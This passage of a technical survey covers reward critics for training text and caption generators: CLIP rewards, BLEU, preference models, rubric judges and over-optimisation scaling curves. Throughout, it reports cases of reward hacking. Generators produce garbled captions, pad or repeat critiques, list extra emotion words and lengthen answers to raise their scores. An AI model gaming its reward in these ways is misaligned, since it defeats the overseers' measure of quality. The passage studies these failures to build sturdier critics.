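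The character samples are similarly mixed. Three of the five "evil" stories from CARP CoOp contain real wrongdoing, such as threatening a small girl or shooting a man in the head, which is better than repeating the word "evil", as stories from the plain critic tend to do. Another is about a dog that hates toast. Only one of the ten "good" stories clearly centres on a good deed, with the narrator packing free food for needy children. Several others are just cheerful, with hugs, an outing with a cousin or a playground slide. When the only alternatives are neutral and evil, a happy mood may be enough for both the critic and a reader to choose "good".

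### Adding grammar to an image-caption reward

*Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) found a similar problem and repaired it differently. It trained a model to write captions that CLIP scores as close to the image. CLIP never learned to judge whether a sentence is well formed, so the captions soon included strings such as "motion position area motionn".

The team added a small network, called a grammar head, that estimates from a caption's embedding whether the caption is grammatical. They made bad examples by repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words in human captions. They trained the grammar head and CLIP's text encoder together, keeping CLIP's original matching task in the loss so that the encoder wouldn't lose what it had learned about images. The new reward was twice the scaled CLIP score plus the probability that the caption was grammatical.

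The table compares the results with those of a model trained on CIDEr, a score based on the word sequences a caption shares with human captions. The retrieval column shows how often a CLIP model ranked the right image first when given only the caption.

| Source of captions | CLIP score | Right image ranked first | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on CIDEr | 0.759 | 20.9% | 124.9 |
| Model trained on CLIP | 0.860 | 42.5% | 11.2 |
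| Model trained on CLIP and grammar | 0.793 | 35.8% | 71.0 |
| Human | – | 29.5% | – |

The garbled captions identified their images better than human captions did, according to another CLIP model. The paper treats this as a sign of distinctive captions, but the same result would also be expected if the captions exploited something that CLIP models have in common. Adding grammar lowered both CLIP-based measures but brought the captions much closer to human ones.

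In a comparison on 50 images, people preferred the grammar-aware captions to those of the CIDEr-trained model by 51.0% to 30.8%, with the rest tied. Against a model trained only to imitate human captions, the margin was 49.0% to 41.8%. The comparison didn't include captions from a model trained with the plain CLIP reward, so only the automatic measures and printed examples show the effect of the grammar head.

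Shuffled human captions may not resemble the mistakes that a captioning model makes when it exploits CLIP. *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues, 2024) therefore used such a model's own bad captions as negative examples. With one image encoder, this reduced the average number of repeated words per caption from 11.8 to 2.7. The CIDEr-trained model averaged 1.4.

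Some newer caption rewards don't use similarity scores. *CapRL++* (2026) rewards a caption if a language model can use it to answer questions about an image the model can't see. *CCCaption* (2026) still lists wordy captions and severe hallucinations among the problems of training captioning models by reinforcement learning.

CARP CoOp has no equivalent of the grammar head, and none of its six labels concerns writing quality. The 91 clusters included critiques of clunky wording, punctuation and confusing sentences. One could try using these clusters as a penalty alongside the wanted label, although they would have to work on machine errors that human authors rarely make.

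### Subtracting a neutral description

Another fix keeps the written preference and compares it with a neutral description, or baseline. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP to train a simulated humanoid robot from sentences such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", with "a humanoid robot" as the baseline. The direction from the baseline's embedding to the goal sentence's embedding should represent kneeling, while other directions may reflect the background or camera angle.

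Their method draws a line through the two embeddings. Write a for the distance between the image and the goal measured along this line, and o for the image's distance from the line. The reward is then

R = 1 − ½ × [ a² + (1 − α)² × o² ],

where the experimenter sets α between 0 and 1. At α = 0, this is the ordinary cosine. At α = 1, distance from the line doesn't matter, and the reward depends only on the image's cosine with the goal minus its cosine with the baseline.

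The same formula could be used with stories. Suppose "a sad story" and "a story" have a cosine of 0.9. A funeral scene has a cosine of 0.30 with the first and 0.28 with the second, while a cheerful but typical story has 0.32 with both. The cheerful story ranks higher by plain cosine with "a sad story". At α = 1, the formula reverses the order, giving the funeral scene 0.984 and the cheerful story 0.975.

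*Constrained Look-ahead Guidance for Interference-Aware Flow Editing* (2026) describes a simpler version for editing images, which directly subtracts the similarity to the original description from the similarity to the new one. A softmax over two labels ranks texts in the same order as this subtraction, because

p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−t·(s₁ − s₂))).

A baseline therefore acts like a single competing label. It needs no examples or training, but it removes only the features that the preference and the baseline share. If CARP associates sadness with funerals, subtracting "a story" would not remove that association.

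There is less evidence for the baseline than for the grammar head. The robot learned five of eight poses with a 100% success rate, all without the baseline. Rocamonde and colleagues tested the baseline separately on kneeling, where it brought the rewards closer to human labels, especially for smaller CLIP models. They didn't show that it made the robot kneel more reliably. The choice of CLIP model had a much clearer effect, as the robot knelt successfully every time with the largest model and never with the three smaller ones.

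Tasks with several steps are harder. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested similarity rewards in three games and found that the rewards stayed high when they negated an instruction, reversed the order of its steps or left some out. Agents trained with these rewards often did worse than agents rewarded only for exploring. They argue that rewarding a wrong action does more harm than failing to reward a right one, and propose a yes-or-no reward to make the first error less common. Baumli and colleagues also used a yes-or-no reward, but a single image was enough to show whether their agents had reached a goal. A story is more like the games because its meaning can depend on the order of events, which neither a baseline nor a set of topic labels tests.

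## Other critics: reference matching, preference models and rubric judges

CARP and the image rewards all compare embeddings. In 2025 and 2026, researchers also trained generators with other types of critic. A reference matcher compares the output with an existing text, a preference model learns from people's choices between pairs of texts, and a judge is a language model that follows written instructions.

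| Critic | What goes in | What comes out | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference matcher | The output and a reference text | A similarity score | Good texts that differ from the reference score badly |
| Preference model | The prompt and the output | A score with no fixed zero | It rewards whatever tended to accompany people's choices, such as length |
| Judge | One or more outputs and a written preference or list of criteria | A rating, a choice or a critique | It is slow, and its verdicts are coarse and depend on the instructions |

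### Matching a reference text

BLEU, a metric from machine translation, measures similarity by counting shared word sequences. For sequences of one, two, three and four words, it computes pₙ, the share of the output's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference. The score is

BLEU = min(1, exp(1 − r/c)) × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4),

where c is the length of the output and r the length of the reference. The first factor penalises outputs that are shorter than the reference.

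Suppose the reference is "The old boat drifted slowly home" and the output is "The old boat drifted home". All five of the output's words match, as do three of its four word pairs, two of its three triples and one of its two four-word sequences. BLEU multiplies these fractions and takes the fourth root, so 1 × 0.75 × 0.67 × 0.5 gives 0.71. It then multiplies by 0.82 because the output is one word shorter than the reference, for a final score of 0.58. "By evening the skiff had made its way back" means much the same as the reference but shares only the word "the" with it, so it scores close to zero.

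Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, found that BLEU works surprisingly well for open-ended writing. They compared several metrics with users' choices between two chatbot answers to each of 889 prompts. BLEU with five references matched the users' choices 74.2% of the time. A preference model with 27 billion parameters did slightly better (the paper gives both 75.6% and 77.6%), and always choosing the longer answer matched 65.1% of the time. The quality of the references mattered a lot. With a single reference, BLEU matched the users' choices more than 72% of the time if Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o had written the reference, but only 60.9% of the time if a model with half a billion parameters had.

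They then used BLEU as a GRPO reward, with 5,000 prompts from a pool made up mostly of writing tasks. A seven-billion-parameter generator's average score on four benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 44.6, compared with 45.9 when an eight-billion-parameter preference model supplied the reward. On the creative tasks in one benchmark, the two trained generators scored 66.7 and 67.2. A language model graded all these benchmarks. Two of the paper's authors also compared 120 pairs of answers. One rated the BLEU-trained generator's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other did so in 52.5%. Both figures include ties, so the second author may have preferred the other generator's answers more often than the BLEU-trained generator's.

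Chang and colleagues attribute BLEU's success to correct facts and proper formatting, which a good answer is likely to share with the reference, but two good stories may share neither. A reference can also only be used to show a preference by example. To make stories sadder with BLEU, one would need a suitably sad continuation for every training prompt, and the reward would favour that continuation's plot and wording as well as its sadness.

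Embeddings can recognise a paraphrase that BLEU misses, but their scores may be close together. *Shaping Explanations* (Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues, 2025) trained a generator to explain answers to Italian medical-school entrance questions, and part of the reward was the output's cosine similarity to a tutor's explanation. Most explanations had high cosines with each other, so the team took the output's cosine with the tutor's explanation, subtracted its cosine with the average embedding of texts from the dataset, and multiplied the difference by 4. For example, an output that has a cosine of 0.85 with the tutor's explanation and 0.70 with the average gets 0.60, while a vaguer output with cosines of 0.75 and 0.72 gets 0.12. The average embedding serves the same purpose as the neutral description in the robot experiments.

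Three language models then compared the generators' explanations. The embedding reward came first with an Elo rating of 1554, followed by ROUGE-L (1507) and a language-model judge (1481). ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The gap of about 74 points between first and last corresponds to the embedding reward winning 60% of comparisons against the judge. A tutor's explanation is a better target than a reference story, because most good explanations of the same answer cover the same steps.

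Other papers deal with weak outputs differently. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) gives no reward for cosine similarities up to a threshold and rescales those above it to run from 0 to 1. This helps only if some outputs pass the threshold. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) adds the reference to each GRPO group. Suppose four outputs have rewards of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the reference has 0.8. Without the reference, the output with 0.4 is above average and becomes more probable. Adding the reference raises the average to 0.42, so all four outputs are below average.

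For fiction, the encoder can also be trained to respond to a chosen quality. Liu, Bahja and colleagues (2025) did this in *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* to generate stories in the style of Twain, Austen, Dickens or Hardy. They first tested general-purpose encoders on pairs of passages from novels on the same subject. The encoder they later chose gave an average cosine similarity of 0.72 for passages by the same author and 0.66 for passages by different authors. Training it on pairs labelled for similarity of style changed these averages to 0.68 and 0.27.

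The gap between same-author and different-author scores became about seven times as large, but the scores within each group also spread out. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the chance that a same-author pair outscores a different-author pair rose from about 75% to 91%, a much smaller gain than the wider gap suggests. The trained story generator reached an average style score of 0.893, higher than the other open models tested. But the same encoder supplied both this score and the reward, so the result shows that training raised the encoder's score, not that readers would recognise Austen's style.

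### Matching a human critique

The reference can also be a critique. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used human critiques to train a judge that compares two answers, writes a critique and then names the better answer. The judge can then provide rewards for a generator.

Developers usually reward such a judge for naming the answer that people preferred. With only two options, however, it can often be right for a bad reason. Wang and colleagues found that when Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly, its critique was flawed in 26% of cases. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figure was 34%. Some of these critiques made false claims, and others complained about trivial points while missing the main fault. The team therefore set the judge's reward to

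- −1 if its output has the wrong format,
- 0 if it names the wrong answer,
- 1 if it names the right answer but its critique differs too much from the human one,
- 1 + λ if it names the right answer and its critique is similar enough.

The experimenter sets λ between 0 and 1. To measure similarity, another language model extracts the main points of the human's and the judge's critiques and matches them. Recall is the share of the human's points that the judge also makes, and precision is the share of the judge's points that match the human's. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

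The team first tried recall as the reward. In a check on 49 examples, recall over all the points in a critique had agreed best with human labels of whether the critique was correct, at 94% with the strongest matching model. But during training the judge learned to write far too many critiques, and its reward rose while its benchmark results got worse.

F1 penalises unmatched points, but with longer training the judge began to repeat the same critique and its outputs became excessively long. It also chose the right answer less often, even as its reward for critiques rose. To see how both tricks can work, suppose the human critique makes two points and the matching model counts every repetition as a separate point.

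| The judge's critique | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the human's points and two others | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Both of the human's points and eight others | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| One of the human's points six times and two others | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The long list in the second row has perfect recall. The repetition in the third row raises F1 above 0.5, the threshold the team used, without adding any new criticism. The team responded by instructing the matching model to check for repeated arguments first.

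A similar problem occurred in *AffectGPT-R1* (2025), which trained a model to name the emotions in a video. The model learned to list many emotion words, because each extra word might match the reference and synonyms did not count against it. To counter this, the paper added a penalty based on the number of words listed.

Only part of the training data had human critiques, so Wang and colleagues trained another model to predict the similarity reward for the rest. They had to keep updating it because a fixed version became less accurate as the judge's writing changed. For a judge with seven billion parameters, the critique reward raised accuracy on general assistant tasks from 71.3% to 73.8%. On LitBench, the test of creative writing by Fein and colleagues, it made almost no difference (65.4% and 65.8%). The human critiques were about assistants' answers, so they may not teach a judge much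 about stories.

### Learning from pairwise choices

A preference model gives each text a score r, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer text A to text B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Suppose story A scores 1.2 and story B scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a reader prefers A is 0.69. If the reader in the training data chose A, the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37, and training pushes the two scores apart in proportion to 0.31, the predicted probability of B. If the reader chose B, the loss is 1.17, and training pushes the scores towards each other in proportion to 0.69.

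Only differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. Unlike a cosine, the difference has a definite meaning, because it is the logarithm of the odds that readers prefer one story to the other. A difference of 0.8 gives exp(0.8) = 2.2, or odds of 2.2 to 1 in favour of A. If a third story, C, scores −0.4, readers should prefer B to C at the same odds, and A to C at 2.2 × 2.2, or about 5 to 1, which is 83% of the time.

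This also makes the KL coefficient β easier to interpret. The optimal generator multiplies the probability of A relative to B by exp(0.8/β). At β = 1, this factor is 2.2, the same as the readers' odds. At β = 0.1, it is about 3,000, although nearly a third of readers would have chosen B.

A single score per text can't represent every pattern of taste. If half of readers love a gruesome ending and half hate it, versions with and without that ending score the same, just as they would if nobody cared. The model also learns whatever predicts people's choices, so its quality depends on how they made those choices.

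Fein and colleagues built LitBench from stories that Reddit users wrote in response to the same prompts, treating the story with more upvotes as the preferred one. Older stories have had longer to collect votes, so the researchers kept a pair only if the winner was posted later. They also required at least ten upvotes per story and a clear difference between the two. The longer story won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter winners were balanced. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

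Filtering the data improved accuracy more than adding data did. A small preference model trained on 395,000 pairs without the rule about posting times levelled off at about 65% accuracy. Trained on 1.03 million pairs that followed the rule but were not balanced for length, it reached about 70% and strongly preferred longer stories. Both versions did worse than the same model trained on the much smaller filtered set.

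In LitBench, stories with detailed inner thoughts, witty dialogue and references to the act of storytelling were more likely to win, while those with sustained first-person narration or long passages of world-building were less likely to. A simple model using 32 automatically learned features of this kind predicted 61% of the choices. A critic trained on LitBench might learn to reward the same features. They may well reflect good writing on average, but a generator could add inner thoughts to every scene whether or not they help.

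A standard preference model like this one judges overall appeal. For it to judge sadness, people would have to choose the sadder story in each pair, as workers did for vividness in Ziegler and colleagues' study. For one model to cover many preferences, its training data would have to include the stated preference with each choice.

### Reading both texts together

Preference models and judges usually process the prompt and the passage as one text, so in each layer of the network, the representation of any word can depend on words in either part. CARP embeds the two texts separately.

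Given the passage "The knight spared the thief" and the preference "the knight shows mercy", a joint model can connect "knight" in the preference with the subject of "spared" in the passage, and then check whether sparing someone is merciful. If the preference is "the thief shows mercy", it can make a different comparison. CARP has to use the same passage embedding for both preferences.

Encoding the passage and the preference separately saves little computation during training, because a training run usually rewards one preference and every continuation is new. Scoring 64 continuations takes 64 forward passes with a joint model, compared with 64 passes to encode the passages and one to encode the preference. In practice, joint encoding takes more computation mainly because developers tend to use much larger models for it.

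There is some evidence that reading two texts together helps. In Weller and colleagues' tests, a language model that processed questions and documents together easily answered questions on which embedding models failed. The evidence from training is less direct. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, trained a small critic called PrefBERT (150 million parameters) on 19,000 rated examples. It takes a reference answer and an output as one input and predicts a human quality rating. They then trained copies of the same three-billion-parameter generator, each with a different reward: PrefBERT, ROUGE-L, BERTScore (which compares the embeddings of individual tokens) or a three-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry preference model. GPT-4 and human raters scored the answers from 1 to 5.

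| Reward | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Average words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting generator) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| Preference model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |

With GPT-4 as the judge, PrefBERT clearly beat BERTScore. This may be because PrefBERT reads the reference and the answer together, but it had also learned from human ratings, while BERTScore had not. PrefBERT's advantage with human raters is uncertain because the overall figure of 3.36 doesn't fit the paper's averages for the three datasets, which are all between 3.5 and 3.6. The four raters were also among the paper's authors, although they didn't know which model had written each answer.

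The preference model also reads the prompt and answer together, which gives a critic more information but doesn't remove a bias towards length. Its reward rose mainly with length, and after 60 steps the generator was already writing up to the limit of 1,024 tokens. GPT-4 rated these answers as highly as those from the generator trained with PrefBERT, but human raters found them worse than the starting generator's.

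### Judging against written criteria

A language-model judge restores the flexibility that made CARP attractive, because a new preference needs only new instructions. Instructions can also be more precise than a critique. For example, they can require a hopeful ending that doesn't undo the loss at the centre of the story. If the preference has several parts, the instructions can list them as a rubric, a set of criteria that the judge checks one by one.

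Recent work on creative writing combines judges with other rewards. *RLMR* (2025) uses one reward for writing quality and a separate check of stated constraints, and ensures that any output breaking a constraint gets a negative advantage. Subtracting a fixed penalty from the quality score can't guarantee this. Suppose four stories score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 for quality, and the first is twice as long as the user asked for. A penalty of 0.2 lowers its score to 0.7, which is still above the group's new average of 0.625, so training would still make it more probable. The penalty would have to exceed 0.3 to bring the story below average, and this threshold varies between groups.

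*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) starts with a preference model's score and, during training, adds penalties for faults described in written criteria. In creative writing, it added a penalty at step 10 for dialogue that sounds deep but contradicts itself, and another at step 15 for garbled text. A rubric written before training might have left out both faults.

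Judges can also explain their decisions. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) objects that critics such as those trained on LitBench output a score or a choice but can't explain why one story is better. It trains a judge that writes out its reasons, then uses that judge to train a story-writing model. *Writing-Zero* (2025) compared a judge with a preference model that outputs only a score. The generator trained with the preference model produced responses with an average length of 1,872, including 417 of needless explanation or self-praise. With the judge, the averages were 1,292 and 58. The two generators also used different training algorithms, so the judge may not account for the whole difference.

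Other results are less favourable to judges. In Pappone and colleagues' experiments, the generator trained with the judge as its reward was rated lowest of those trained by reinforcement learning, and its results varied more between runs. Judges can also favour longer texts, and some inputs cause them to give plainly wrong scores.

Rubric judges are also expensive. Castricato and colleagues' example run scored up to 1.28 million continuations in about an hour on one GPU. A judge that wrote 200 tokens about each would produce 256 million tokens. That would cost about $500 with GPT-5 mini or $3,800 with Gemini 2.5 Pro at the prices Wang and colleagues list, not counting the charge for processing the stories. BLEU is much cheaper, and Chang and colleagues found it up to 48 times faster than even an eight-billion-parameter preference model.

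Scoring critiques while others are still being generated can reduce the extra training time. When Wang and colleagues trained their smaller judge, generating critiques took 95 seconds per step and comparing them with human ones took 113. Overlapping the two cut the total step time from 289 to 196 seconds, compared with 156 seconds without the critique reward.

### Turning a verdict into a number

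The simplest method is to ask for a rating from 1 to 5 and rescale it with (rating − 1)/4, so that 4 becomes 0.75. But if all the stories in a group get a 4, they all have an advantage of zero and the generator learns nothing from them.

The judge's next-token probabilities contain finer information. Suppose it is about to rate two stories, and the most probable rating for both is 4.

| | Probability of 3 | Probability of 4 | Probability of 5 | Average rating | Reward |
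|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story 1 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 3.9 | 0.725 |
| Story 2 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 4.3 | 0.825 |

Averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, gives the stories different scores. This requires access to the probabilities, and it may work less well if the judge writes an explanation first, since after an explanation that supports a 4, nearly all the probability may fall on 4.

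If the judge compares two stories at a time, each story's score can be the share of its comparisons that it wins. A group of eight has 28 pairs. Judges can favour the story they see first, so it is safer to compare each pair in both orders, which takes 56 judgements. A knockout tournament needs only seven comparisons, but it eliminates a good story that is paired with the best one early on. Wang and colleagues used a double-elimination tournament, in which a story drops out after two losses. This takes 14 or 15 comparisons for eight stories.

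Such scores are only relative. A story that both the judge and the readers would call bad can win a weak group, and it then gets as much reward as the winner of a strong group.

A rubric's reward is usually a weighted sum of the criteria met. Suppose vivid imagery, a consistent plot and a hopeful ending have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A story with vivid imagery and a hopeful ending but a contradictory plot gets 0.7, while a consistent story with a hopeful ending but plain prose gets 0.5. If consistency is essential, it should be a condition for getting any reward, just as Wang and colleagues' judge gets a reward only if it makes the right choice.

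### Accuracy on creative writing

LitBench allows a direct comparison between these critics. The figures below are the percentages of test pairs in which each critic chose the story with more upvotes, so chance is 50%. Fein and colleagues averaged the untrained judges' results over both orders of the stories.

| Critic | Fein and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry model trained on LitBench (8 billion parameters) | 78 | – |
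| Judge trained on LitBench, choice only | 78 | – |
| Judge trained on LitBench, explanation first | 72 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no training on LitBench | 73.1 | 76.3 |
| GPT-5, no training on LitBench | – | 76.2 |
| Judge trained with human critiques (32 billion) | – | 74.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3, no training on LitBench | 70.0 | 65.4 |
| Skywork preference model, general training (8 billion) | – | 65.9 |
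| Llama 3.1, no training on LitBench (8 billion) | 58.1 | – |

Training on relevant preference data clearly helps small models. The Bradley–Terry model trained on LitBench is about 12 points ahead of a preference model of the same size trained on general data, and 20 points ahead of an untrained judge of that size. Its lead over the best large judges is less certain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored three points higher in one paper than in the other, while DeepSeek-V3 scored nearly five points lower, probably because the instructions, setup or model version differed. These judges date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

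Explaining the choice first made the trained judge less accurate, even though the explanations came from a much stronger model, GPT-4.1. Working through the steps usually helps in mathematics, but Fein and colleagues suggest that written reasoning adds noise when judging stories. This is a reason to doubt that a judge's explanation shows what makes a story good, even when it sounds convincing.

The 78% also depends on the kind of text. The best critic trained on LitBench scored 50%, 67%, 48%, 47% and 54% on five tests of writing quality that consist largely of machine-written drafts and edited versions of them. Four of these scores are close to chance.

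The critic did little better on whole stories written by a language model. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then asked 46 people to compare the story the critic ranked first with the one it ranked last. The readers chose the top-ranked story 56.4% of the time. This tests steering directly, because best-of-64 selects the top-ranked story. Readers should see a larger difference between the first and last of 64 stories than between two random ones, so the critic was probably even less reliable for ordinary pairs. Either the stories were all of similar quality, or the critic ranked them by qualities that mattered little to the readers.

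### Benchmark accuracy and the trained generator

Developers often choose a critic by its score on a general benchmark such as RewardBench 2, released in 2025. Wang and colleagues tested 22 critics on both RewardBench 2 and LitBench. The correlation between the two scores, calculated from their figures, is 0.83, mostly because weak models do badly on both. Among the 14 critics that scored above 68% on RewardBench 2, it is only 0.15. For example, the preference model URM scores higher than ArmoRM, another preference model, on RewardBench 2 (80.0% to 69.0%) but lower on LitBench (63.0% to 71.6%).

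Even a benchmark of the right kind may not predict how well a critic works as a reward. Razin and colleagues found that accuracy on a standard dataset was negatively correlated with the early improvement in the gold score, partly because reward variance also matters. Chang and colleagues trained generators using BLEU as the reward, with references from different language models. They found a correlation of 0.34 between a reference source's agreement with human choices and the trained generator's performance. They call this moderately strong, but it would account for only about 12% of the variation, and it could easily be due to chance because there appear to be only five sources.

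A better critic can still make a large difference. Wang and colleagues trained one generator with their seven-billion-parameter judge and another with a judge that had learned without human critiques. The judges' average scores across seven benchmarks were only about two percentage points apart, at 63.4% and 61.6% (calculated from the individual results; the paper prints a higher average for the first). Four language models compared the generators' answers and preferred the first generator's in 52% of cases and the second's in 39%. The first generator's answers were also shorter, so a preference for longer answers doesn't explain the result.

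The difference between the judges was even clearer with best-of-n on a programming test, where running the code shows whether an answer is correct. The unsteered generator solved 77.1% of the problems. With the better judge choosing among eight answers, this rose to 86.0%. With the other judge, it fell to 76.3%, 75.8% and 75.0% with two, four and eight answers. That judge chose correct programs slightly less often than a random draw would have, which no one would have expected from its benchmark average.

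## Measuring over-optimisation

Optimising a generator against a critic more and more strongly, and recording true quality at each stage, tests the critic more directly than benchmark accuracy does. This takes a very large number of quality judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a large critic as the gold standard. Several later studies have followed their design.

### A large critic in place of human raters

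The large critic was a preference model with six billion parameters from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. Its score served as the gold score in the following procedure:

1. A generator with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, which covered a broad range of instructions.
2. The gold model scored both answers, and the higher-scoring one always counted as the preferred answer. This gave 100,000 comparisons, of which the team kept 10% for validation.
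3. The team trained smaller critics, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons.
4. They steered the generator with one of the small critics, using either best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with both the small critic and the gold model.

These models all belong to the GPT-3 family and are small by current standards. The team shifted the scores so that the generator averaged 0 before optimisation, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

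The paper shows what best-of-n selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" when a critic with 12 million parameters scored the answers.

| n | Selected answer | Small critic's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
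| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The small critic's score never falls as n grows, because extra candidates cannot lower the maximum. The gold score moves up and down for a single prompt and shows a smooth trend only when averaged over many prompts.

### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues measured the strength of steering by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the unsteered generator. They found that these two formulas fitted the average gold score well:

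best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α and β are fitted separately for each critic and method. This β is unrelated to the KL coefficient that the experimenter sets. Roughly, α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly the critic's errors reduce that improvement.

For best-of-n, the curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). (One of the paper's captions gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but this is the value of d at the maximum.) With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats. Solving log n − (n − 1)/n = 4 gives n of about 147.

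| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak is broad, so stopping at 64 samples loses only about 1% of the possible gain, and continuing to 1,000 loses about 5%. The gold score would return to 0, the level of the unsteered generator, at about 24 million samples.

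The KL formula is an upper bound, and Beirami and colleagues also proved that it overstates the true divergence by at most 2n(n − 1) × δ, where δ is the probability of the generator's most likely text. At n = 147, the error is below 0.005 nats if no text has a probability above one in ten million, which is realistic for a passage of fiction. For a prompt with short answers such as "A sponge", δ may be so large that this limit on the error is useless. The fitted curve then still describes how the gold score depends on n, but comparing it with reinforcement learning at the same KL divergence becomes less exact.

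For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals β × d. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, it peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.7, or 7.4 nats. Lowering β to 0.4 moves the peak to 20 nats and raises the score to 1.79. The best stopping point is therefore very sensitive to the quality of the critic. The same is true of best-of-n, where lowering β from 0.25 to 0.20 in the earlier example moves the peak from 147 samples to about 1,400.

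Gao and colleagues chose both formulas because they fitted the data, not because a theory predicted them. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right for very small d, because its slope becomes infinite there, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated less well. They found no satisfactory formula for the small critic's own score. Anyone using these curves to decide when to stop optimising therefore needs some gold scores first.

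With reinforcement learning, the gold score both rose and fell at much larger KL divergences than with best-of-n. Each training step starts from the generator that the previous step produced, so the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, whereas in best-of-n it grows only with the logarithm of n. A generator can also change in ways that affect neither the reward nor quality, which adds to the divergence. A KL limit that is safe for one method may therefore be much too loose or too strict for the other.

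The two methods looked more alike when the team plotted the gold score against the small critic's score. Reinforcement learning had the larger gap between the two scores at first, but later reached a higher peak gold score.

### Critic size, data and generator size

Larger critics were more robust to over-optimisation. With the generator and the number of comparisons held constant, β fell smoothly as the critic grew, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted critics of every size. A larger critic therefore mainly delayed and reduced the later loss of quality.

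More data also helped, but the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, critics of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data helped much less than collecting more. The validation loss was 0.686 with 2,000 comparisons, against log 2 (0.693) for guessing. Going through the same comparisons four times lowered it only to 0.684, while 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Larger critics didn't need noticeably less data to do clearly better than chance, although Gao and colleagues mention that other internal results contradicted this.

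There was also weak evidence that two critics with the same validation loss are equally robust to over-optimisation, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data. If so, validation loss could be an easy way to estimate robustness, at least among critics trained on the same kind of comparison.

The paper compared generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with better answers and gained less from optimisation against the critic. It did not appear to find the critic's errors sooner, since its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence and the gap between the critic's score and the gold score was nearly the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The paper also warns that its curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a critic, which the tested models could not do.

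### The effect of the KL penalty

The reinforcement learning runs described so far had no KL penalty. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, using a generator and a critic with 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL divergence, runs with a penalty scored higher on the small critic, but their gold score was no better.

Suppose an unpenalised run has a critic score of 1.2 and a gold score of 0.8 when it passes 10 nats. A penalised run that settles at 10 nats might have a higher critic score of 1.4, but its gold score would still be about 0.8. The penalty would then have the same effect on quality as stopping the unpenalised run early.

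This is consistent with the theory of the KL penalty, in which the optimal generator has the highest average reward possible at its KL divergence. That reward is the critic's score, and in this experiment the extra reward came entirely from the critic's errors.

The result calls for some caution. Replying to comments on an online summary of the paper, its first author, leogao, wrote that the result was sensitive to the training settings and that the team was less confident in it than in their other results, although they had seen the same behaviour in other environments. A penalised run needs more steps to reach the same divergence, and he guessed that these extra steps might do something unusual to the generator. PPO's own limits on each update may also have restrained the unpenalised runs.

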